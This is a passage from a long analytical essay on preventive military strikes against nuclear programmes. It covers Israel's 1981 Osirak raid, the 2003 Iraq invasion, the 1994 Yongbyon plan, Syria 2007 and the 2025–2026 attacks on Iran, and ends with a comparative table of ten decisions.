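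The raid cannot explain all of this growth. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and Reiter notes that the Iranian revolution had already made Saddam keener on a bomb. But Saddam's conversation with Jafar and the decision to hide the programme both came soon after the attack.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraq built something else. The KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disguise and disperse their plants, and to design buildings whose walls would blow away in a bombing, leaving a structure that could be repaired quickly.

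With the reactor gone, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. From 1982 to 1987, its scientists tried gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers. They also worked on electromagnetic separation, which sorts the isotopes with magnets. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq housed both projects at the complex that Israel had bombed, which worried many of the staff. Iraqi engineers later took up centrifuges and had one working by August 1990. Jafar expected to have enough centrifuges by 1993 or 1994 to supply material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had material for two by 1995.

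This programme could produce more bomb material than Osirak, and no foreign technicians were watching it. Braut-Hegghammer's brief adds that a successful strike can leave outsiders with a false sense of security. When the American-led coalition bombed Iraq in 1991, it knew little about the enrichment work and missed large parts of it. UN inspectors found and dismantled those parts after the war.

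### Did the delay matter?

Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam had no bomb in January 1991, when the coalition went to war to drive his army out of Kuwait, and that inspections after the war kept him from getting one. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* makes this case, and the former White House official Kenneth Pollack made it earlier. In 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, Israeli specialists were convinced that Osirak would by then have made enough plutonium for weapons if it had not been bombed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*.

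The most careful version of this argument that Reiter discusses is Jeremy Tamsett's. Tamsett argues that enrichment was so difficult that Iraq lost the decade by being forced into it. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. He also points out that by 1991 Iraqi engineers had not solved several problems that any bomb would have posed, such as shaping the explosives that compress its core. On this evidence, Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

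Reiter accepts that, without the raid, Saddam might still have started a secret programme once he found that he could not use Osirak, but thinks he would have done so later than he did. If Iraq would have started three years later and worked at the same pace, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb three years closer. The delay in the earlier test for a limited strike is then minus three years. The benefit is negative, so the strike fails the test even though Israel lost almost nothing in carrying it out.

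If the raid delayed Iraq's weapons programme, the delay had value even though nobody in 1981 could have predicted the invasion of Kuwait. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a war, a coup or a change of mind will end a weapons programme. A three-year delay then gives a 14 per cent chance that one of these will end it, and a ten-year delay gives a 40 per cent chance. Israel's supporters can fairly say that delay is a reasonable aim even without a plan for using the extra time. But they still have to show that the raid caused a delay, and the evidence from inside Iraq makes this doubtful. The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, thought that Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait, and concluded that the raid was "not an example of effective delay".

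Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 came much closer to a clear success. Its aircraft destroyed a reactor of North Korean design at Al Kibar, which, like Osirak, was a single site above ground. The Arms Control Association suggests that such an attack can end a programme if the target country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild, and Syria did not rebuild. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera* reports that Begin announced the 1981 raid on Osirak himself, although military intelligence wanted to claim that the aircraft were Iranian. After the raid on Syria, Israel kept silent for more than a decade. Syria denied building a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably helped, because it let Syria's president avoid public humiliation that might have forced him to respond.

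### The invasion of 2003

Before 1991 American intelligence agencies had missed most of Iraq's secret enrichment programme. In October 2002 they made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. President George W. Bush used these claims to argue for war, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to overthrow Saddam. This was a preventive war, since there was no sign that Saddam was about to attack them, though Bush called it pre-emption.

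The historian Melvyn Leffler does not think Bush was eager to fight. A roundtable on his book from the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations (SHAFR, 2024) describes Bush as committed to "coercive diplomacy", which meant threatening force in the hope that Saddam would give way. The threat got IAEA inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

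After the invasion, an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country. Its final report of 2004, by Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The team found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some munitions from before 1991. Duelfer believed that Saddam still hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Saddam had also wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons, which made it harder to convince the United States that he did not. The case is close to Debs and Monteiro's model of mistaken preventive war.

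The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2014 that Congress had provided $815 billion for the war, excluding interest on war borrowing and most of the future cost of veterans' care. Just before the war, the White House budget director had suggested $50 billion to $60 billion, so the war cost at least 13 times the forecast. Nearly 4,500 American service members died. The Iraq Body Count project documented more than 100,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011.

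The invasion settled the question that a limited strike would have left open. American inspectors could go wherever they liked, and no later Iraqi government has tried to build a bomb. But the invasion caused almost no delay, because Iraq had no active programme to delay. It may have prevented a revival that Saddam hoped for but had not begun.

### The plan to strike Yongbyon

North Korea's programme centred on Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang with a small reactor, a much larger one under construction, and a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea admitted in 1992 that it had taken damaged fuel rods out of the small reactor in 1989 and extracted some plutonium from them. By early 1994 South Korean officials thought the North had enough plutonium for one to three weapons, according to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and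 Tests America's Resolve*.

That spring North Korea began unloading the rest of the small reactor's fuel, which held enough plutonium for several more bombs. The larger reactor was a greater long-term worry. According to the PLRC, the American defence secretary, William Perry, expected it to be finished in a few years and to produce material for 10 to 12 bombs a year. The Heritage Foundation thought about six bombs a year was more likely.

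The Clinton administration considered destroying Yongbyon with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown* reports that Perry thought it an "impressive plan". The air force could carry it out at a few days' notice with little risk to its crews, and Perry was convinced that it would not spread radioactive contamination. As an attack on a set of buildings, the plan compared well with Begin's raid.

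The danger was that North Korea would respond to a strike by invading the South. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, said, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." The Pentagon estimated that in the first three months of a war, about 52,000 American service members would be killed or wounded and South Korean forces would suffer 490,000 casualties. The Philippine Star's *US foresaw costly victory* (2017) recounts this estimate from Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. It leaves out civilians and North Koreans, whose losses Oberdorfer calls enormous.

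Seoul, the South Korean capital, is only about 25 miles from the border zone, and North Korea had guns and rocket launchers dug in within range of it. North Korea could have done terrible damage to the city even in a war it was certain to lose. American commanders were also unsure they could keep the North Korean army out of Seoul. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Dangerous Mind Game* notes that in December 1993 the air force chief, Merrill McPeak, admitted he did not know whether they could, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said much the same two days later.

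The South Koreans would have suffered most, and their government did not want a war. Declassified records from the National Security Archive show that Perry's South Korean counterpart, Rhee Byoung-tae, told him another war would be "100 times worse" than the Korean War, which Rhee thought had caused two million casualties. Taken literally, this would be several times the population of both Koreas, so it is better evidence of his alarm than of the likely toll. Perry assured him that the United States would not start a war, but said it should not invite one through weakness. He wanted to strengthen the allied forces in South Korea even if North Korea called this provocative.

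These precautions risked inadvertent escalation, because North Korea might have mistaken reinforcements for the start of an attack. Newser's *Pentagon in 1994* credits former president Jimmy Carter with preventing a conflict. In June 1994 he flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments negotiated.

### From a freeze to sixty warheads

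In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down its reactor, stopped work on two larger ones and closed its plutonium separation plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed to watch. In return, an American-led group of countries was to build North Korea two power reactors that were less suited to making bombs, and give it 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Full inspections to establish how much plutonium North Korea had already made would come later. These staged terms made the deal easier to reach because neither side had to trust the other with everything at once, but they also left North Korea with whatever plutonium it had already separated.

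The freeze lasted eight years. If the larger reactor had started in 1996 and made six bombs' worth of plutonium a year, North Korea would have had material for about 40 more bombs by the end of 2002. Perry's higher figure would put the total above 70. The reactor might well have taken longer to build or worked badly, but the freeze still delayed the programme for a long time at a small fraction of the cost of a war.

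Despite the agreement, North Korea secretly acquired equipment to enrich uranium. The Bush administration accused it of this in October 2002, and soon afterwards the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and restarted the reactor. It also separated the plutonium from the spent fuel stored since 1994. On 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

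The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads, 10 more than a year earlier and 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea*, a page on a military statistics website, attributes a far higher estimate, 130 to 150 warheads, to the British institute RUSI, which assumes that North Korea can enrich more uranium. Both figures are small beside the global total, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts at 12,187 in January 2026. But North Korea has tested missiles that could reach the United States, a capability it lacked in 1994.

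### Which costs did the leaders misjudge?

In Iraq, the attackers both times overestimated the danger of not attacking. Begin thought Osirak could soon supply bombs, and Bush thought Saddam had restarted his abandoned nuclear programme. Begin correctly expected that Israel could bear the immediate consequences of the raid, but he did not foresee how Saddam would change his nuclear programme in response. Bush's officials badly underestimated the cost of the war.

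American officials probably did not misjudge how much harm attacking North Korea in 1994 would do, though no war followed to test their estimates. The case for holding back would stand even if those estimates were far too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would have delayed the nuclear programme by five years, that tolerating the programme did 20 units of harm a year and that a war would have done 1,000. Ignoring the small harm from the raid itself, a strike was worth making only if the chance of war was below 10 per cent. If the Pentagon had overstated the losses by a factor of two, the limit would rise to 20 per cent. Luck evidently thought the chance of war was much higher than that.

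Clinton's officials took the danger of tolerating North Korea's nuclear programme very seriously. Perry's estimate for the larger reactor implied that North Korea could have material for 60 bombs within about six years of finishing it, perhaps in the early 2000s. North Korea actually reached 60 warheads more than twenty years later. A strike on Yongbyon might not have done better than toleration. It would probably have missed the plutonium that North Korea had already separated, and it could not have prevented a later, hidden enrichment programme like the one Iraq built after 1981.

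The Bush administration is easier to fault, because it let the freeze collapse in 2002 with no better agreement to replace it and no willingness to use force. North Korea was already cheating, and the deal might have failed anyway. But the cheating involved uranium enrichment, which would have taken years to produce a bomb, while the end of the freeze gave North Korea quick access to enough plutonium for several bombs. After the 2006 test, an American president considering a strike had to worry about nuclear retaliation as well as the artillery near Seoul.

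## Iran, 2025–2026: two attacks and their results

In June 2025 Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been when Israel destroyed Osirak, but it had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants that month and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In early December 2026 ships leaving the Persian Gulf were still coming under attack, and international inspectors still could not find out what remained of the programme.

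### Enough uranium for ten bombs

Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235 in return for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and Iran later went far past the limit. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures in Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). That would be enough for about 10 weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

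Little of the enrichment work remained, because the early stages take most of it. By the standard formula, going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium. If Iran's advanced centrifuges perform as well as outside analysts believe, a single chain of about 175 could produce enough 90 per cent uranium for one bomb in roughly a month.

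A finished weapon would have taken longer, because Iran would have had to turn uranium gas into metal and build a device around it, which Iraq's engineers had not managed by 1991. As far as outsiders knew, Iran's leaders had not decided to try. Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, in its title.

The IAEA monitored the programme closely but not completely. Before June 2025 its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). But on 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because for years it had not properly answered questions about undeclared nuclear material. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began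 that morning.

### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Over the next twelve days its aircraft bombed nuclear and military sites and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which is inside a mountain, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. It gave warning first, and nobody was killed. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

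Trump said within hours that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. In a preliminary assessment that leaked a few days later, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The CIA director then said Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed sites. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

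These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding Fordow might well take years. But if Iran still had its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and a few hundred centrifuges, it would not need Fordow to make a bomb. And if Iran's leaders had not decided to build a weapon, they had no weapons schedule that could be delayed.

### A second war within nine months

In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspectors would return to the bombed sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement. Iran formally ended it in November, after the agency's board passed a critical resolution. Inspectors did return to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025).

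In February 2026 Trump said in his State of the Union address that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. But Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony to Congress that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) quotes her and adds that most experts thought Iran was years away from a weapon.

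American and Iranian officials were again negotiating when Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February. They struck hundreds of targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but American officials also spoke of overthrowing the government and of punishing it for killing protesters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that Iran was building a "shield" of missiles and drones around its nuclear programme, and that the United States had to act before Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated against Americans.

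Rubio's "shield" is a standard argument for preventive war, since it assumes that an attack would be harder later. His other reason sounds pre-emptive, but the Iranian attack he feared would have been a response to an Israeli one. An American president might have prevented both attacks by restraining Israel.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them, and some of its strikes hit data centres. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about one-fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Pakistan failed within days and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades.

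The memorandum did not last. On 20 June, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that the strait was closed again, and military commanders accused the United States and Israel of violating the ceasefire, according to The Straits Times' *Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over ceasefire violations* (2026). American forces resumed their strikes in July after an attack on a commercial ship, according to ABC15's *US military says it is striking Iran* (2026). In September, envoys exchanged messages through mediators in New York, the first such contact since July, but neither side announced a change of position, according to Al-Monitor's *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026).

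On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the June memorandum as the end of the war, but most news organisations count the fighting since July as part of the same war. In mid-November American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island and Iran launched drones at Bahrain, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By early December the United States relied mainly on its blockade, and Iran refused to reopen the strait until Washington met seven conditions.

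### What the bombs destroyed and what inspectors lost sight of

The two campaigns did a lot of visible damage. They also ended most of the monitoring that would have shown what the damage meant.

| Part of the programme | Before 13 June 2025 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three working enrichment plants (Fordow and two at Natanz) | Under regular inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, with no sign of repair |
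| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, never inspected | IAEA does not know its location, condition or contents |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | Unverified |
| Low-enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kg | Unverified |
| Inspections | Almost daily | Only at the Bushehr power plant |

The damage to the three plants is the least disputed of these findings. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants known to be working at the time. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged facilities.

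Grossi's inspectors reached that conclusion from satellite images, and he warned that nothing replaces access to the sites. Satellites can show whether Iran is clearing rubble at Fordow, but not what is in a tunnel. Iraq did not rebuild Osirak after the 1981 attack, and Iran would also have good reason to put any new centrifuges somewhere that has not been bombed.

Inspectors lost track of the uranium stockpile in June 2025, when they stopped work during the bombing and then left the country for their safety. In March 2026 the IAEA estimated that slightly more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium was still at Isfahan and that there was more at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). The Isfahan amount would be enough for nearly five bombs by the agency's yardstick, but it is less than half of the stock.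 The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the material had not moved, which is weak evidence for judging whether the war succeeded.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect the material there as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears Iran is moving some of its uranium to the area of the new enrichment plant. The vehicles might also belong to guards or to crews reinforcing the entrances.

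The missing plant is worrying because the uranium needs so little further enrichment. The IAEA wrote that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in the bombed tunnel network, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts were unknown. The plant may be wrecked or may never have had centrifuges. But if it has a few hundred working centrifuges and Iran can get the uranium to them, the loss of Fordow would matter much less.

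The agency says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but it does not claim that Iran has done so.

### Why Iran refuses inspectors

Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that inspections could not return to normal while Trump was making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack its nuclear facilities again. It said the "root causes" of the situation had to be addressed first, JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports. Iranian officials call the attacks unlawful and complain that the Security Council has not condemned them.

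Iran has some grounds for this position. It declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025 and Israel attacked the next day, though Israel had planned the campaign long before. Both wars began while Iran was negotiating with the United States. According to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*, Trump told reporters in late November 2026 that another US strike would "certainly" hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, although he said the United States had seen no real activity there. A government in Iran's position may expect inspectors' reports to help the next attack, even if the inspectors are honest. The United States has its own commitment problem, because Iran has little reason to believe an American promise not to bomb what Iran reveals.

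The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and face no technical obstacle. Iran remains a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges it to account for its nuclear material even when it is under threat. Grossi has suggested gradual steps, which might let Iran start with the sites it considers least sensitive.

Refusing inspectors also suits Iran for reasons besides safety. The United States wants Iran to give up its uranium, which makes the uranium useful in negotiations, and uncertainty about where it is may discourage an attack. Iran would refuse inspectors if it were secretly building a bomb, but also if it only feared more bombing, so it is hard to tell from the refusal which is true.

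On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in two decades. Russia and China voted against it. They also tried to stop the Council from meeting on the subject in October, but lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They could not veto that vote because it was procedural, but they can veto new sanctions. UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 without bringing the inspectors back, so the referral has put little extra pressure on Iran so far.

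### What the two wars cost

The June 2025 campaign did the attackers little harm by the standards of most wars. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel and no Americans died, while Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead. Oil prices rose for a few days and then fell back.

The second war did everyone much more harm, causing thousands of military and civilian casualties across the region, though governments on both sides have reasons to misstate the numbers. The deadliest attack on American soldiers came on 1 March, when an undetected drone killed six army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. A US Army report calls the opening Iranian barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). After the ceasefire broke down, Iran said in July that new American strikes had killed 14 people,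 according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz has not recovered. In early December oil prices were still well over 30 per cent above their pre-war level, according to a later edition of CBS News' *Live Updates*. The White House says the shipping lanes are open and safe, but Kpler, a company that tracks ships, counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and said attacks were at their highest since May.

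The number of attacks is disputed. Cyprus Mail's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026) reports the Revolutionary Guards' claim that five tankers hit sea mines on 1 December alone. The British navy's reporting centre recorded only two incidents in the first four days of that month, after at least 17 in November. Maritime agencies often blame unknown projectiles where Iran blames mines. Iran may be exaggerating to frighten shipowners away from routes it has not approved. If so, the agencies' lower counts are the better guide to the damage.

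By November the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending. That figure excludes the extra that households and businesses around the world have paid for fuel, which may well be a larger sum. Republicans lost control of Congress that month, and Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war."

Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, are harder to replace than money. According to American press reports citing unnamed officials, US forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors during the twelve days of June 2025, roughly a quarter of the stock. THAAD is the army's main defence against longer-range ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon had budgeted for only about a dozen new interceptors that year. US forces have very likely fired many more in the 2026 war, which has lasted much longer, but the Pentagon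 does not publish how many remain. Interceptors fired in the Gulf are also no longer available for a crisis over Taiwan or Korea.

Iran has also suffered heavy economic losses. US Central Command said in November that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of Iranian crude oil exports. The Wall Street Journal found that roughly $1 billion worth had got through. Both figures can be true, since a blockade can do great harm even if some oil gets past it. But Iran says it is also exporting more by other routes.

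### The case that force worked

Trump and Rubio argue that the attacks kept a dangerous government from getting the bomb, and that this justified the consequences. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any obvious civilian need, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations before the first attack. Inspectors could report how much uranium Iran had but could not remove it. If Iran's leaders had decided to make a weapon, inspectors might have given only weeks of warning before the country had enough weapons-grade uranium for one.

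The strikes removed that option, or at least made it much harder to use. By November 2026, seventeen months after the first attack, Iran had no bomb and had not repaired any of its three main enrichment plants. Even if it dug out the uranium, it would have to enrich and shape it while American and Israeli intelligence watched for such work.

The war may have strengthened the argument that tolerating an Iranian bomb would have been dangerous. Iran had no nuclear weapon when it closed the world's most important oil route and fired on several of its neighbours. With one, it might have done the same and relied on the bomb to deter a response. Trump told reporters after the elections that he would strike again because, in the long term, "it's the only answer". Rubio argued in November that victory meant Iran never having a weapon, whether because it lacked the equipment or because it lacked the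 money. On that view, the blockade can still help after the bombing stops by limiting Iran's money.

Iran's lack of a bomb in 2026 is weak evidence that the attacks prevented one, because most experts did not expect it to have a weapon by then anyway. Supporters of this argument also have to explain why Trump needed a second attack if the first had worked as he said.

### The case that force made things worse

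Critics answer that the attacks left the attackers unable to watch a programme they could watch before. In May 2025 the IAEA could say how many kilograms of each kind of uranium Iran had. In November 2026 it could not say with confidence where any of that uranium was, apart from the fuel at Bushehr. Shafaq News reported in June 2026 that three months of war had brought no major change in the agency's overall assessment of the programme.

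The attacks may also have strengthened Iran's reasons for wanting a bomb. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States killed him. His son, who succeeded him, has seen Iran's enemies attack it twice while it had no bomb and was negotiating. Saddam Hussein pursued a bomb more seriously after a much smaller raid in 1981. But Iran's new leaders could conclude that trying to build a bomb would bring a third attack.

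The June 2025 strikes seemed to be a rare case of a limited attack that stayed limited, but they left Iran's uranium unaccounted for, and doubts about what Iran was doing later helped Trump argue for the second war. Bas and Coe's model predicts something similar, because an attacker that can no longer observe a programme grows more suspicious with each period without news.

This argument also has weak points. Iran chose to keep the inspectors out and could let them back in at any time. The old monitoring was less complete than its defenders sometimes imply, since inspectors had never seen the Isfahan plant and Iran had restricted some of their powers since 2021. The first attack also did not make the second inevitable, because Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, chose to start it for reasons that went well beyond uranium.

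Whether the June 2025 strikes were worth making depends heavily on how much of the second war's harm is attributed to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tolerating the programme did 20 units of harm a year, the strikes did 5, and the later war did 100. If the strikes delayed the programme by two years, they prevented 40 units of harm and were worth making unless they raised the chance of the later war by more than 35 percentage points. If they delayed it by six months, they prevented 10 units and the limit falls to 5 points. With these numbers, the Pentagon's estimate and the leaked assessment support opposite conclusions if the strikes raised the chance of war by between 5 and 35 points.

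### Evidence that could settle it

A full count of the enriched uranium would help most to show what the strikes achieved. If inspectors found nearly all 440.9 kilograms in sealed or collapsed tunnels, the strikes would have kept Iran from reaching its stock as well as destroying centrifuges. If much of it was missing or had been moved to another site before the bombing, the attackers would have destroyed the parts of the programme that Iran needed least.

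The Isfahan plant matters almost as much. The IAEA has not had a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges for years, and they are small enough to move by lorry. A working plant at Isfahan would suggest that the real delay was months, while an empty hall would support the Pentagon's longer estimate.

Inspections cannot show what Iran's leaders intended. Braut-Hegghammer could judge the effects of the Osirak attack only because she was able to interview Iraqi scientists after Saddam's fall. For Iran, records of the leadership's meetings before June 2025 and in the months after would show whether anyone had ordered work on a weapon before the attack, and whether the attack changed the leaders' minds. An earlier order would greatly strengthen the case for force, but a first order given afterwards would suggest that the attack, like the smaller one on Osirak, pushed the country's leaders towards a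 weapon.

It would also help to know how close the two rounds of negotiations were to succeeding. If Iran was ready to ship its uranium abroad in February 2026, the war should be compared with a deal, and it compares badly. If Iran was only playing for time, the alternative to war was closer to tolerating the nuclear programme.

Some evidence will emerge over time even if nobody cooperates. An Iranian nuclear test in the next few years would be hard to reconcile with the claim that force had worked. Ten years without a test would be more ambiguous, because a blockade, a change of government or the fact that Iran had not previously decided to build a bomb could each explain it.

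### An opponent without nuclear weapons

Iran had no nuclear weapons, which limits what we can learn from its case about attacking a great power. The worst it could do to the United States was kill soldiers in the Gulf and raise the price of oil, and Trump accepted both risks. Kennedy and his advisers, by contrast, had to consider retaliation that might have killed millions of people.

The fighting stayed conventional partly for this reason. Israel and the United States killed Iran's head of state on the first day and kept bombing for weeks. If Russia or China were attacked this way, its leaders might fear losing their nuclear forces and use them first. Iran's restraint in June 2025, when it gave warning before firing at the base in Qatar, is also poor evidence of how a stronger state would behave.

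The harm caused by this war is also an imperfect guide to the harm that attacking another rival would cause. Iran did so much economic damage because it lies beside a narrow strait. Another rival would have different ways to retaliate, and a great power would usually have more of them.

The problem of finding the material is more relevant to an attack on a great power. The United States and Israel had years of inspection records before the first attack and controlled much of Iran's airspace during the wars, yet they still do not know where all the uranium is. An attacker would probably know less about a great power's secret sites and have a harder time reaching them.

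The attackers could also plan to return. In December Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, and the Associated Press reported that Netanyahu had come close to ordering some, which his office denied. An attacker can accept a short delay if it can strike again whenever the programme recovers. Against a nuclear-armed rival, each further attack would bring a new risk of nuclear war. If every attack had a 5 per cent chance of starting one, three attacks would together have a 14 per cent chance.

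## What the nuclear cases show when compared

The table compares ten decisions. Its entries mix what officials believed at the time with what historians and inspectors have since found, because few governments left clear answers to all five questions.

| Decision | Cost of toleration | Cost of the attack | Delay | Escalation | Intelligence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | Atomic attack on US cities | War across Europe | Doubtful without occupation | Full war from the start | Few recent photographs | No attack; Soviet test in 1949 |
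| US and missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Mostly political | 18,500 US casualties if invasion followed | Short without a blockade | High | About 30 of 48 missiles located | Blockade, then a trade |
| US and China, 1963–64 | "Intolerable" (Kennedy) or modest (Robert Johnson) | Reprisals on Taiwan and US bases | 4–5 years | Likely if the US acted alone | Wrong about the bomb's material | No attack; Chinese test in 1964 |
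| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Growing threat | Long land war | Uncertain | High | Unsure of hitting every missile | Threats, then talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | "Another Holocaust" (Begin) | Low | Disputed | Low | Partial | Reactor destroyed; secret programme followed |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Material for 10–12 bombs a year | Low for the raid itself | Years, but separated plutonium left intact | Very high | Main sites known | Eight-year freeze; test in 2006 |
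| US and Iraq, 2003 | Iraqi bomb within the decade | $50–60 billion forecast, $815 billion spent | Almost none | Full war from the start | Wrong | Invasion; no active programme found |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A plutonium reactor | Low | Long | Low | Good | Reactor destroyed, not rebuilt |
| Israel, US and Iran, June 2025 | Uranium for about 10 bombs | About 30 dead in Israel | Months to two years | Contained for eight months | Good on declared sites | Plants wrecked; uranium unaccounted for |
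| Israel, US and Iran, 2026 | Stronger Iranian missile "shield" | $48.3 billion and thousands of casualties | Unknown | Regional war | No access to bombed sites | War unfinished |

The escalation leaders expected distinguishes the five attacks from the five cases of restraint better than their fear of the rival's bomb, which differed little between the two groups. American officials, for instance, expected the Soviet bomb to endanger their own cities and still held back. Leaders who held back mostly expected a strike to start a war they could not bear, while those who attacked faced a target without nuclear weapons and thought they could cope with its response. Intelligence was poor in both groups.

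### What predicts an attack

Ten famous cases are a poor sample, and the first large statistical study of the subject reached a different conclusion about the drawbacks of attacking. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They defined an attack as any government-authorised use of force against facilities related to a weapons programme that was meant to delay a bomb, and they included attacks made during a war. All the targets were states without nuclear weapons.

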